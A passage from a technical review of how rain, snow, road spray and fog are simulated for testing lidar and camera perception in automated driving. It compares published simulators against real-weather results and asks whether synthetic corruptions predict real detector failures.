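Suppose the pedestrian's jacket has a reflectivity of 0.3 and is 50 metres from the sensor. In rain of 10 mm/h, its echo is about 86 percent as strong as in clear weather. A 3-millimetre drop produces a stronger echo than the jacket only if it is within 3.7 metres of the sensor, and a 1-millimetre drop only if it is within 2.1 metres.

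LISA's detection threshold is a weak point. Kilic and colleagues set it to the echo of a surface that reflects 90 percent of the light at the sensor's maximum range, which is 120 metres for the KITTI lidar. Under this rule, a surface with a reflectivity of 0.1 disappears beyond 40 metres in dry air, even if the clear recording contains points from such surfaces farther away. Rain of 10 mm/h shortens this limit only to 38 metres, so LISA would delete many of the same points without rain.

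This may be why the detector PV-RCNN scored almost the same in LISA's rain and snow. Its AP for moderately difficult KITTI cars was 56.31 percent in rain and 56.32 percent in snow, compared with 79.40 percent in clear weather. This can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of PV-RCNN scored 41.79 percent in rain and 55.50 percent in snow.

Kilic and colleagues also tested three detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, which includes real rain. They compared LISA with an older rain model by Goodin's group and with the chamber-based fog model from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, which they adapted to use the extinction coefficient of rain. The scores are mAP for vehicles, in percent:

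| Detector | Clear | Real rain | LISA | Adapted fog model | Goodin's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 11.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 11.7 |

All three detectors scored lower in LISA's simulated rain than in real rain, and for two of them the adapted fog model came closer to the real-rain scores. The comparison is rough because the real rain fell on different streets at an unknown rate, while the simulated rates apparently averaged about 20 mm/h.

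Training on LISA's rain improved the scores in real rain by 5.7, 2.3 and 2.8 points. But PV-RCNN gained more from training on Goodin's rain (4.5 points) than on LISA's, although Goodin's is by far the least realistic of the three simulations, judging by the table. A gain from training is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. *Sunshine to Rainstorm* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with another detector on about 3,000 rainy Waymo frames, and training on LISA's rain raised the mAP only from 65.3 to 65.5.

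### Snowflakes that block part of the beam

LISA weakens every echo according to its distance. In real snowfall, one beam may meet a flake while the next one passes between flakes. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, therefore change only the beams that meet a flake:

1. For each laser line of the sensor, the program scatters flakes at random over a flat slice of air around the car. The flakes are opaque spheres that reflect 90 percent of the light. Their number and size depend on the snowfall rate, which goes up to 2.5 mm/h.
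2. For each beam, it finds the flakes in the way and calculates the share of the beam's width that each one covers. Parts of a flake that are hidden behind a nearer flake don't count. Whatever share remains reaches the object.
3. It calculates each echo in proportion to reflectivity times share, divided by the square of the distance.
4. It adds up echoes that overlap in time and places the point at the highest peak.

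The lidar pulse is about 3 metres long, so echoes from two snowflakes closer together than that can merge into one peak. LISA does not model this effect because it treats the pulse as infinitely short.

At 5 metres, the beam is 15 millimetres wide, so a 5-millimetre flake covers a third of it. The other two-thirds of the light reaches the pedestrian's jacket at 50 metres, but the flake's echo is 150 times as strong as the jacket's. The lidar therefore records a point at the flake instead of at the pedestrian, while a neighbouring beam that hits no flake still records the pedestrian at full strength.

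The flat slice saves computation but exaggerates the effect of single flakes. A flake that covers a third of the width of a round beam covers only a ninth of its area. In this example the flake's return would still be the strongest by a wide margin, but at longer distances the simplification can produce false points that a three-dimensional model would not.

### Why a wet road returns less light

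Dry asphalt is rough, so it scatters light in all directions, including back toward the sensor. A film of water reflects some of the light like a mirror, and because the laser strikes the road at a shallow angle, that light continues forward, away from the car. The rest enters the film, scatters off the asphalt and has to cross the water's surface again to return to the sensor.

The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a smooth water surface reflects. For a lidar 1.75 metres above the road, this share is about 5 percent at 5 metres, 24 percent at 10, 49 percent at 20 and 70 percent at 40. These figures are for the polarisation that loses the least light, which Hahner and colleagues assume the manufacturer chose. Because the loss increases with distance, the distant road disappears from the point cloud first.

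Their wet-ground program adds up the light that bounces between the asphalt and the underside of the water surface before it escapes:

T_total = T_air × ρ₀ × T_water / (1 − ρ₀ × R_water)

T_air and T_water are the shares of light that cross the surface on the way in and out, ρ₀ is the reflectivity of the dry road, and R_water is the share the surface reflects back down. The program then mixes the wet and dry values according to the water's depth. At 0.6 millimetres, water fills half of the assumed 1.2-millimetre road texture, so each value counts for half. Finally, the program deletes points weaker than the sensor's noise. It estimates the noise level from the echoes in the recording, which should avoid the problem with LISA's fixed threshold.

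### Results in real snow

Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on 3,469 clear scenes from Seeing Through Fog and added simulated snow to every tenth training sample. They tested the detectors on 1,404 scenes with heavy snowfall and 2,512 with light snowfall. As rivals they used LISA, their own earlier fog program, and DROR, a filter that removes isolated points before detection. The table gives the AP for moderately difficult cars in heavy snow, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

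| Detector | Clear training | DROR filter | Fog | LISA | Snow | Snow and wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.7 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 36.6 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 36.7 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 36.1 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
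| PointPillars | 30.9 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

Both versions of the new simulation outperformed every competing method for all seven detectors, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Training with the snow program raised the detectors' average score from 36.9 to 38.2, a bit less than a quarter of the way to their clear-weather average of 42.8. In light snow the gain was only 0.3 points.

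When Hahner and colleagues used the wet-ground program alone, it raised the average score by 0.6 points. Adding it to the snow program lowered the average from 38.2 to 38.0. Missing road points may matter little for detecting cars on the road. The DROR filter made every detector worse because it also removed real points from cars.

Nobody measured the snowfall rate in the test scenes. A scene counted as "heavy" if the DROR filter would remove at least 80 points from a 10-metre-long box in front of the car. The results therefore show that the simulation helps when there is a lot of clutter near the sensor, but not whether a simulated snowfall rate of 2.5 mm/h matches 2.5 mm/h on the road.

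### How tyres make plumes

Road spray needs only a wet road and fast traffic. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (Walz, Bijelic and colleagues, 2021) estimates that roads in North America and Europe are wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, compared with 12 occurrences of dense fog.

A tyre throws up water in four ways, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, take from a 1978 report on trucks. It pushes a bow wave ahead of itself and side waves outward, carries a thin film around on its surface, and picks up water in its grooves and flings it out behind. The car's underside and mudguards catch most of the water from the bow wave and the film. For the grooves, the volume of water per second is

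K × b × v × h

Here K is the share of the tyre's width taken up by grooves, b is the tyre's width, v is the speed and h is the depth of water in the grooves. If grooves make up a quarter of a 20-centimetre tyre's width and hold water 1 millimetre deep, the tyre throws up about 1.4 litres per second at 100 km/h. Most drops are between 0.2 and 6 millimetres wide, with an average of about 1 millimetre.

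A moving vehicle drags air behind it, and this turbulent wake carries the spray drops forward and gathers them into clumps. In *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models*, Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues (2022) found that more than 84 percent of the spray points in one scan belonged to distinct clusters. The clusters first moved in the vehicle's direction and then slowed down.

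In clear weather, a compact group of lidar points above the road is almost always a solid object, so a detector trained in those conditions can mistake a clump of spray in a traffic lane for a vehicle. The spray's forward motion adds to the resemblance. In rainy Waymo scenes, Huang and colleagues found that one detector's precision (the share of its reported vehicles that were real) fell from 44.8 to 32.3 percent, while its recall (the share of real vehicles it found) fell only from 84.1 to 80.0 percent. False alarms are dangerous too. *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* (Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues, 2021) names spray as a possible cause of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

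### The spray machine

Spray from a wet road is hard to reproduce because the water film changes with every pass, so Walz and colleagues generated spray from a car fitted with a 100-litre tank, a pump and nozzles. This car overtook a test car and cut in front of it, once at 70 km/h with the test car at 60, and once at 100 km/h with the test car at 80. The test car carried a camera behind the windshield, two lidars on the roof and a radar in the grille.

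When the cars' speeds differed by 10 km/h, the spray blocked the camera's view for 3 to 4 seconds, even with the wipers at full speed. When they differed by 20 km/h, it blocked the view for about 1 second. These times are approximate because a human observer judged from the images whether it was still possible to steer safely.

In a second test, both cars stood still, 10 metres apart. With the wipers off, drops on the windshield in front of the camera reduced the detector's AP to practically zero. With the wipers on, AP was 0.71 by day and 0.29 at night, but it fell to 0.04 at night when the spray car's brake lights were on, because the spray scattered their red light.

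The two lidars failed in opposite ways. One of them, a Velodyne HDL64, spins its whole housing and throws the water off. It kept detecting the spray car but also recorded a tail of false points, which grew from 13.5 metres at 60 km/h to 22 metres at 100 km/h. In the slower test, the detector reported a ghost object in every scan while the spray car was 16 to 24 metres ahead. The other lidar, a Velodyne VLP32C, spins inside a fixed housing, where a film of water built up in front of the optics. The standing test gave these averages:

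| Condition | HDL64: points | HDL64: AP | HDL64: AP, strict | VLP32C: points | VLP32C: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4,993 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,015 | 1.00 |
| Coarse spray | 5,219 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1,001 | 0.91 |
| Fine spray | 5,480 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 128 | 0.18 |

The film reduced the measurable points from 2,015 to 128, a loss of 94 percent, although the paper's conclusion gives 96 percent. The fine spray degraded the returns more, probably because large drops run off the housing while small ones stick. During driving, the wind partly cleaned the VLP32C, which captured a few points on the spray car up to 28 metres away.

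Point count is a poor measure of how well a lidar works in spray, because false echoes increased the HDL64's count. These echoes also made the spray car's box much less accurate, as shown by the HDL64's strict AP, which requires boxes to overlap the labels by 70 percent instead of 50.

LISA, Hahner's snow program and the spray simulations of Yang and Linnhoff all leave out water on the sensor housing. A detector can pass every test with these programs and still stop detecting the road within seconds once the housing gets wet. This film of water, like drops on a windshield, needs its own model or a test with real water.

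The radar detected the spray car throughout. Like fog droplets, most spray drops are smaller than the radar's 4-millimetre waves and scatter them only weakly. Walz and colleagues saw no disturbance in the radar data, so they didn't calculate any scores. They also cite trials from 1998, in which spray from a truck at 60 km/h weakened lidar signals by up to 20 decibels, a factor of 100. According to Linnhoff and colleagues, the radar in those trials was only marginally affected. The evidence that radar can find a vehicle through spray is good, but it is of little use for judging whether radar can find weaker targets, such as a pedestrian.

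### Simulating plumes

The most direct of the three main ways to simulate a plume is to follow the drops. Yang and colleagues added a spray emitter to the rear wheels of vehicles in CARLA. It releases drops at rates taken from the tyre formulas, and the drops then move under gravity, crosswind and the turbulence behind the vehicle. A litre of water makes almost 2 million drops of 1 millimetre, so the program simplifies the plume by giving all drops the same size, moving them in groups of ten, and removing each group when it hits something or after 1.5 seconds.

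To test the result, they trained the detector PointPillars on 16,000 sunny Waymo frames plus 1,600 rainy frames, either real or simulated. On real rain, the simulated frames gave a 3D AP of 78.5 percent, compared with 76.1 for the real ones. Under the stricter overlap rule, the simulated frames did worse, at 36.4 against 38.6. The simulated frames also raised the strict score on sunny scenes from 50.2 to 56.7, a gain unrelated to spray. Part of the benefit may therefore come from new traffic scenes or exact labels rather than realistic rain.

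In an earlier paper, *The Effect of Spray Water on an Automotive LIDAR Sensor*, Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues simulated spray in the graphics program Blender, with parameters set from measurements. Linnhoff and colleagues object that the resolution of that paper's lidar was too low to show the clusters.

Their own method skips the individual drops and simulates the clusters. They drove a small car and a large van over a watered track in Darmstadt at 50 to 130 km/h and fitted a model to the lidar data:

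- **Size.** Each cluster is a sphere, with a typical radius of 30 centimetres. Faster vehicles and wetter roads produce more clusters.
- **Movement.** A cluster starts at the speed of the vehicle, and air resistance slows it down.
- **Echoes.** A beam that crosses a fresh cluster typically has a 10 percent chance of returning an echo from it. This chance decreases exponentially as the cluster dissolves.
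- **Attenuation.** Inside clusters, the beam weakens with an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, the same as in fog with a visibility of 150 metres.

With the fitted air resistance and no wind, a cluster from a van at 100 km/h is still moving at 27 km/h after half a second. By then the gap between it and the van has grown by about 8 metres. Tracking software could mistake it for a second, slower vehicle.

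Attenuation is the least certain part of the model. A beam that crosses 5 metres of clusters and returns keeps 82 percent of its strength, compared with 1 percent in the worst case behind the truck in 1998. The model may therefore suit cars and vans but make objects behind a truck's plume too easy to detect.

Linnhoff and colleagues trained two detectors on clear scenes with simulated spray and wet roads, and tested them on 1,463 frames of real spray. Some of these came from roads after rain and some from a heavily watered track. The AP for vehicles within 50 metres, in percent, was:

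| Training or filter | PV-RCNN, wet road | PV-RCNN, watered track | Voxel-RCNN, wet road | Voxel-RCNN, watered track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 58.0 | 51.3 | 61.0 | 56.2 |
| Simulated spray | 75.4 | 59.4 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| LISA rain | 67.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Hahner's fog | 43.3 | 47.9 | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Clear, with DROR filter | 52.5 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 54.7 |

PV-RCNN's gain of 17 points on wet roads is far larger than any gain from simulated fog or snow in Hahner's tests. PV-RCNN improved mainly because it became less confident in ghost objects. Training on simulated fog lowered the same detector's score by almost 15 points, so training on the wrong weather can make a detector worse. But Voxel-RCNN gained less than a point on wet roads, and the test frames cover only six combinations of vehicles, speed and road. The labels also depend on radar, because the researchers discarded any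 tracked object that the radar did not confirm.

A third method copies plumes from real recordings. In *Reconstruction and Synthesis of Lidar Point Clouds of Spray*, Shih, Liao and colleagues (2022) match simulated particle movements to real spray, create variations and add these to clear scans. The source recordings come from Waymo, and most contain rain as well as spray, so the plumes may include raindrops. Huang and colleagues criticise the method because it gives the spray points no intensity and does not remove weak points elsewhere in the scan.

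Their own program, DRET, moves the drops with a game engine, calculates their intensities with Hahner's fog formula and deletes weak echoes as LISA does. They compared 10,000 scans from each program with real rain and found that DRET came closest overall in intensity and in the number of points at each distance. The programs differed little as training data, though. Shih's plumes raised mAP from a baseline of 65.3 to 66.0, and DRET raised it to 65.9.

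### Labels for spray points

To tell whether a ghost object comes from spray, a tester has to know which points are water. In *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) labelled these points by hand to make SemanticSpray, a dataset of 16,565 scans in which each point is classed as background, vehicle or spray. The spray class includes water thrown up by the recording car. The recordings come from the Darmstadt track and appeared in *Road Spray in Lidar and Radar Data for Individual Moving Objects* (Linnhoff, Elster and colleagues, 2022).

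The paper reports totals of 6.23 million background points, 48,400 vehicle points and 21,500 spray points. That works out to fewer than 400 points per scan, so the totals are probably misprints or cover only part of the data. If the proportions are right, only about 0.3 percent of all points are spray, but there are almost half as many spray points as vehicle points.

Piroli and colleagues used the labels to train a network that separates weather from solid objects. At a threshold that detected 95 percent of one class, the network misclassified 0.02 percent of the other. The training and test scans come from the same track, so this result doesn't show how well the network would recognise spray on a public road.

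### Learned generators

Physics models need sensor details that manufacturers often keep secret, and each of the simulations above leaves something out. In *WeatherGen*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore train a network to produce scans in snow, fog and rain. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from scans and can then turn pure noise into a new scan step by step. It works on a range map, an image in which each row is a laser line, each column is a direction and each pixel stores a distance.

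Such a network needs many examples, and real scans of bad weather are scarce. Wu and colleagues first make approximate bad-weather scans from clear ones by dropping points according to distance, adding random noise and applying a learned correction. They also train the network to reduce the difference between its output and real bad-weather scans. They report that the network's scans resemble real data more closely than those of earlier simulators, and that training on them improves object detection in bad weather.

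Resemblance to real scans is useful for training, but for testing, WeatherGen has the same drawbacks as the video model RealWeather. A tester can't set a rate in mm/h and has to check that the pedestrian is still in the scan. If the real scans contain no snowfall above a certain rate, the network also has no data on what heavier snow looks like. Hahner's program can calculate the result for a higher rate from the same optics, although nobody has checked that result against measurements either.

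Yang and colleagues ran into this limit when they combined the two approaches. They used a physics simulation in CARLA to move the spray but trained a network on Waymo data to predict the intensity of each point. The Waymo data had no labels for spray, so the network's predictions for spray points were inaccurate. The team replaced them with random values around 0.0025, the intensity they had measured in real spray.

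## Which perception failures survive under realistic weather models

A metamorphic test counts a violation when a detector loses a pedestrian at 50 metres under a fog overlay. The engineer wants to know whether the detector would miss the same pedestrian in real fog. Most studies that compare simulated with real weather measure something easier, either how far the average score falls or whether the better models stay ahead of the worse ones. Both results can match perfectly between simulated and real weather even when none of the individual failures are the same.

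Suppose ten pedestrians stand along a street, five near the car and five far away. In real fog, a detector misses four of the far ones. Under an overlay, which whitens everything equally, it misses four of the near ones, who wear pale coats in front of pale walls. It finds six of ten both times, so its score falls by the same amount. If a second detector finds eight of ten in both tests, the two detectors also rank the same in both. But an engineer trying to fix the overlay failures would be working on four pedestrians whom the detector finds in real fog.

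### How far the score falls

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, ran one detector, Faster R-CNN, through several kinds of bad weather. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions (noise, blur and compression as well as weather) to Cityscapes photographs at all five severities. They also used Foggy Cityscapes and BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 real driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. A second version of the detector trained on the normal photographs plus copies repainted in the style of random paintings, which keep the shapes of objects but replace their textures. The scores are AP in percent:

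| Test | Clear or day | Bad conditions | Same, after repainted training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions, average | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Computed fog, 600 m | 36.4 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 32% |
| Computed fog, 300 m | 36.4 | 25.1 | 29.9 | 42% |
| Computed fog, 150 m | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 | (almost no loss) |
| Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
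| Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

One passage of the paper gives the densest fog an extinction coefficient of 0.2 per metre, which would mean a visibility of 15 metres. The methods section and the results table give 0.02, the value that Foggy Cityscapes uses.

Michaelis and colleagues concluded that robustness to the corruptions corresponds to robustness in natural weather. The repainted copies helped in every row, which supports this conclusion, but the sizes of the gains do not. The largest gains were on Foggy Cityscapes, which the paper counts as a natural condition although its fog is simulated. In the real recordings, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.0 points, about as much as detectors in other fog experiments varied between training runs.

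In the row for real rain, this detector lost almost nothing, whereas the one Tremblay's group tested on rainy nuScenes images lost at least half its score. A weather label guarantees little about what an image shows. Michaelis and colleagues explain that many BDD100K images labelled rainy show only a wet road. An overlay that matches the score loss on one of these datasets therefore cannot match the loss on the other.

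Testers also can't use how different an altered image looks to predict how much a detector's score will drop. On ordinary photographs, Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector they tested tended to keep slightly more of its score under the corruptions that changed pixel values most (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness change every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, while impulse noise ruins only a few scattered pixels but greatly lowers the score.

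Severity numbers are also a poor guide to how much an image is degraded. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured each ImageNet-C severity with SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The fog overlay lowered SSIM by 0.163 at severity 1 and by 0.207 at severity 5, so most of the change occurs at the mildest setting. Frost lowered SSIM less at severity 4 than at severity 3. The strongest Gaussian noise lowered SSIM by 0.067, less than the lightest fog, but on a second index, computed by a neural network, that noise was far more damaging than fog at any severity.

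The fog chamber experiment by Segonne and Duthon is still the best source for the average drop in a detector's performance under controlled conditions. In that experiment, computer-generated fog made the drop look two-thirds larger than it was.

### Do overlays rank models correctly?

A company choosing among several models may not need to know exactly how much performance drops in bad weather, as long as the best model in the test is also the best in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for models that assign a class to every pixel. They measured the mIoU of models trained on clear Cityscapes photographs on both Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and the real bad-weather images of ACDC. They chose severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and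 severity 5 too strong.

The table gives the correlation between the two scores across models, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation. The last column is its square, the share of the differences between models in real weather that such a line accounts for:

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
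| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, so researchers don't need to photograph bad weather, though they add that the match is weak for fog and brightness. A model's worst score over the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

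The snow result is impressive, particularly since the overlay looks little like real snow. The overlay can help a tester judge which of two segmentation models copes better with snow. The fog result is too poor to support the same use for fog. The weak match between brightness and night is unsurprising because the brightness overlay makes pictures lighter.

Oddly, frost, which imitates ice crystals on a lens, tracked real fog better than the fog overlay did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that laying a semi-transparent frost photograph over the picture has an effect moderately similar to fog's. Another explanation is that frost is the harder test. At severity 3, Becker and colleagues measured SSIM drops of 0.297 for frost and 0.193 for fog, though on a different set of photographs. A harder test may spread the models' scores out more, which would also explain why the worst score predicted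 ACDC results better than the average did.

Chance could also have affected the measured correlations. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study by the same group, tests 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets, or about 20 per dataset. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7, and one of 0.68 with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The study repeats the claim that corruptions can stand in for real conditions. It also tests 61 object detectors with both overlays and depth-based fog, but not with real weather, so the evidence for the claim comes only from segmentation.

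Correlation alone cannot show that overlays are a reliable proxy for real weather. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 on clear photographs, and each loses 10 points under a fog overlay and 40 in real fog. The correlation between the overlay scores and the real-fog scores is then 1, although the overlay predicted only a quarter of the loss. The overlay also adds no information about the models' ranking, which is the same on the clear photographs.

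### Good models are good everywhere

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models and argued that researchers often mistake higher accuracy for robustness. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on clean images to 75 percent on shifted ones, while another's falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second model has the higher final score but loses almost three times as much accuracy.

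To separate the two, they fitted a line that predicts a standard model's accuracy on new images from its accuracy on the usual ones. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy predicted from the usual images

Models that resisted artificial image corruptions unusually well had little extra resistance to a natural change in the photographs. The natural change was tested with ImageNetV2, a fresh set of unaltered photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. The correlation between models' extra resistance to the corruptions and their extra resistance to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

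Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that performance on them correlated with performance on synthetic blur. They also tested classifiers on drawings, sculptures and toys of familiar objects. Training on heavily altered images reduced a classifier's error rate on these from 63.9 to 53.2 percent and barely changed its error rate on normal photographs. But no training method helped much when classifiers trained on North American shop fronts were tested on French ones, where error rates roughly doubled.

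The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues later calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same training method on the drawings and sculptures, a large gain by their measure. Both sets of results fit the view that synthetic alterations help with real changes in texture and fine detail but not with changes of place or subject. Real bad-weather datasets usually contain both kinds of change, because the foggy pictures also come from different streets than the clear ones. Neither group tested real weather, and all the classifiers date from 2020 or earlier.

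Agnihotri's correlations compare the models' raw scores, so they may partly reflect general quality. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong that effect can be in much larger models. It tested 23 openly available AI models with multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness and others showing the real conditions. Across the 23 models, the published scores give a correlation between artificial and real conditions of about 0.87 for fog and 0.81 for rain. The models range from under 1 billion to 125 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger ones mostly do better on everything.

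Among models of similar ability, the ranking was much less reliable. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters beat Cosmos-Reason2 with 32 billion in all four artificial conditions, by 3.4 to 7.0 points, but lost to it in all four real ones, by 5.2 to 7.4 points. The real videos had different scenes and questions, as He and colleagues point out, so the reversal may have causes other than the weather.

Their training experiment doesn't depend on comparing models. Training on the artificial videos raised one model's accuracy on the real ones from 76.7 to 81.1 percent, though practice with this type of question may account for some of the gain. At a high learning rate, extending training from half a pass through the data to two raised the model's score on artificial videos from 85.7 to 87.4 but lowered its score on real ones from 77.8 to 75.0. A model can therefore improve in simulated weather while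 getting worse in real weather. The detectors that Mohamed and Huang trained on computed fog had similarly improved only in computed fog.

### Adding depth

If distance matters as much as the optics suggest, depth-based effects should expose different weaknesses from flat ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) tested this with 20 effects, most of which use a depth map or a full three-dimensional model of the scene. Their fog follows the standard depth formula. When an effect had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted its strength to match the counterpart's average SSIM at each severity. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, since Michaelis and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between SSIM and a detector's performance.

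Kar and colleagues gave both sets of pictures to a network that estimates which way each visible surface faces, and correlated its errors under different effects. The mean correlation was 0.30 between a flat effect and a depth-based one, 0.32 between two flat effects, and 0.28 between two depth-based ones. Errors therefore differ about as much between a flat effect and a depth-based one as between two flat effects, such as blur and noise, so the 0.30 alone does not show that depth changes the failures. The averages also do not separate out flat fog versus depth-based fog, the comparison of most interest here.

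Most of these pictures show the inside of buildings, where distances are too short for fog to have much effect. Visibility would have to fall to about 16 metres for fog to reduce the contrast of a wall 5 metres away to 40 percent. Results from these indoor pictures may not apply to streets.

Classifiers ranked in roughly the same order in the flat and depth-based tests, with some exceptions. ANT trains a network on especially harmful noise, while AugMix mixes several random alterations of each picture. ANT beat AugMix in the flat test, but the two were about equal in the depth-based test. Adding a third method, DeepAugment, to AugMix helped much more in the flat test than in the depth-based one.

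Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated images by comparing 200 of them with versions made in After Effects, a professional visual effects program. The network's errors on the two sets correlated at 0.80. But the comparison covered only focus blur, with either the near or the far part of the scene out of focus, so it didn't test whether the fog is accurate. The After Effects versions were also simulated.

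### One set of trackers in overlay, depth-based and real weather

The most direct comparison so far is *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), which tests the same three SLAM programs under flat effects, depth-aware effects and real bad weather. SLAM software works out a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. ORB-SLAM2 follows corner-like points from frame to frame, DPVO follows small patches that a neural network matches, and DROID-SLAM matches points all over the picture and keeps correcting the whole path.

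All the simulated weather was applied to a single KITTI drive. The table counts how often each of the two neural programs had the smaller error, measured as the distance between its estimated path and the true one:

| Simulated effects | Comparisons | DPVO better | DROID-SLAM better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel overlays | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| Depth-aware effects | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Combinations, such as rain with changed contrast | 15 | 1 | 14 |

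An engineer would choose DPVO after testing only with overlays, but DROID-SLAM after testing with the depth-aware effects. The depth-aware group also includes low light and sensor noise, so distance may not be the only reason for the different choice.

Thomas and colleagues then ran both programs on drives from 4Seasons, a set of real recordings in different weather, and compared each with the closest combination of simulated effects:

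| Real drive | Simulated counterpart | Better in simulation | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The simulation correctly predicted the better program in two of three cases, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. The winter drive is also only loosely comparable to fog. Each condition has a single real drive on its own route, and the route alone can change which program does better. In clear weather, DPVO was much better on one KITTI drive and DROID-SLAM on another.

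In the evening case, the effect that modelled more of the physics gave the worse prediction. DPVO outperformed DROID-SLAM under the plain brightness and contrast overlays at every severity tested, as it did in the real evening, but the depth-aware low-light effect reversed that ranking. The overlays may have matched the real result by luck, since they contain no headlights, motion blur or automatic exposure.

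More simulated rain didn't always make the task harder either. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the lowest severity to 87.9 metres at the highest. Each setting was run only once, so some of this drop may be random variation, but testers still can't assume that a program that works at severity 5 will also work at severity 1.

The way each program failed was more consistent than its ranking. ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with overlays, 8 of 23 with depth-aware effects and 5 of 15 with combinations. The two neural programs always returned a path, even when it was more than 100 metres off. A car can react when tracking stops, for example by relying on other sensors, but a smooth, wrong path gives no warning. An average over the usable paths would leave out ORB-SLAM2's worst failures.

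### Are the same objects missed?

None of these comparisons reports results for the same individual pedestrian in simulated and real fog. Segonne and Duthon came close by filming the same people in a fog chamber, both in clear air and in fog. In each kind of fog, the scores for pedestrians with and without bulky accessories fell by about the same amount, but these group scores don't show whether the detector missed the same people.

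Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, propose a measure that compares how well perception software handles each object in a real picture and its counterpart in a synthetic one. They used it on rocks in pictures of lunar terrain to find the most realistic way of generating images.

For fog, such a test would need recordings of the same objects in clear air and in real fog. The tester would add simulated fog to the clear recording and compare the objects the detector misses there with those it misses in real fog. The tester should first remove objects that the detector already misses in clear air, since they would count as overlap whatever the fog looks like. If the detector misses 30 of the remaining 100 objects in each kind of fog and the misses are unrelated, about 9 will be missed in both by chance. An overlap of 25 would be strong evidence that the simulation finds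 real failures, while an overlap of 10 would be almost no evidence, though the average score is the same in both cases.

Matching the appearance of real weather can't replace this check. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. The paper warns that this does not show whether models would rank the same way in natural weather, and whether individual errors carry over is a stricter test than whether rankings do.

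### Sorting the failures

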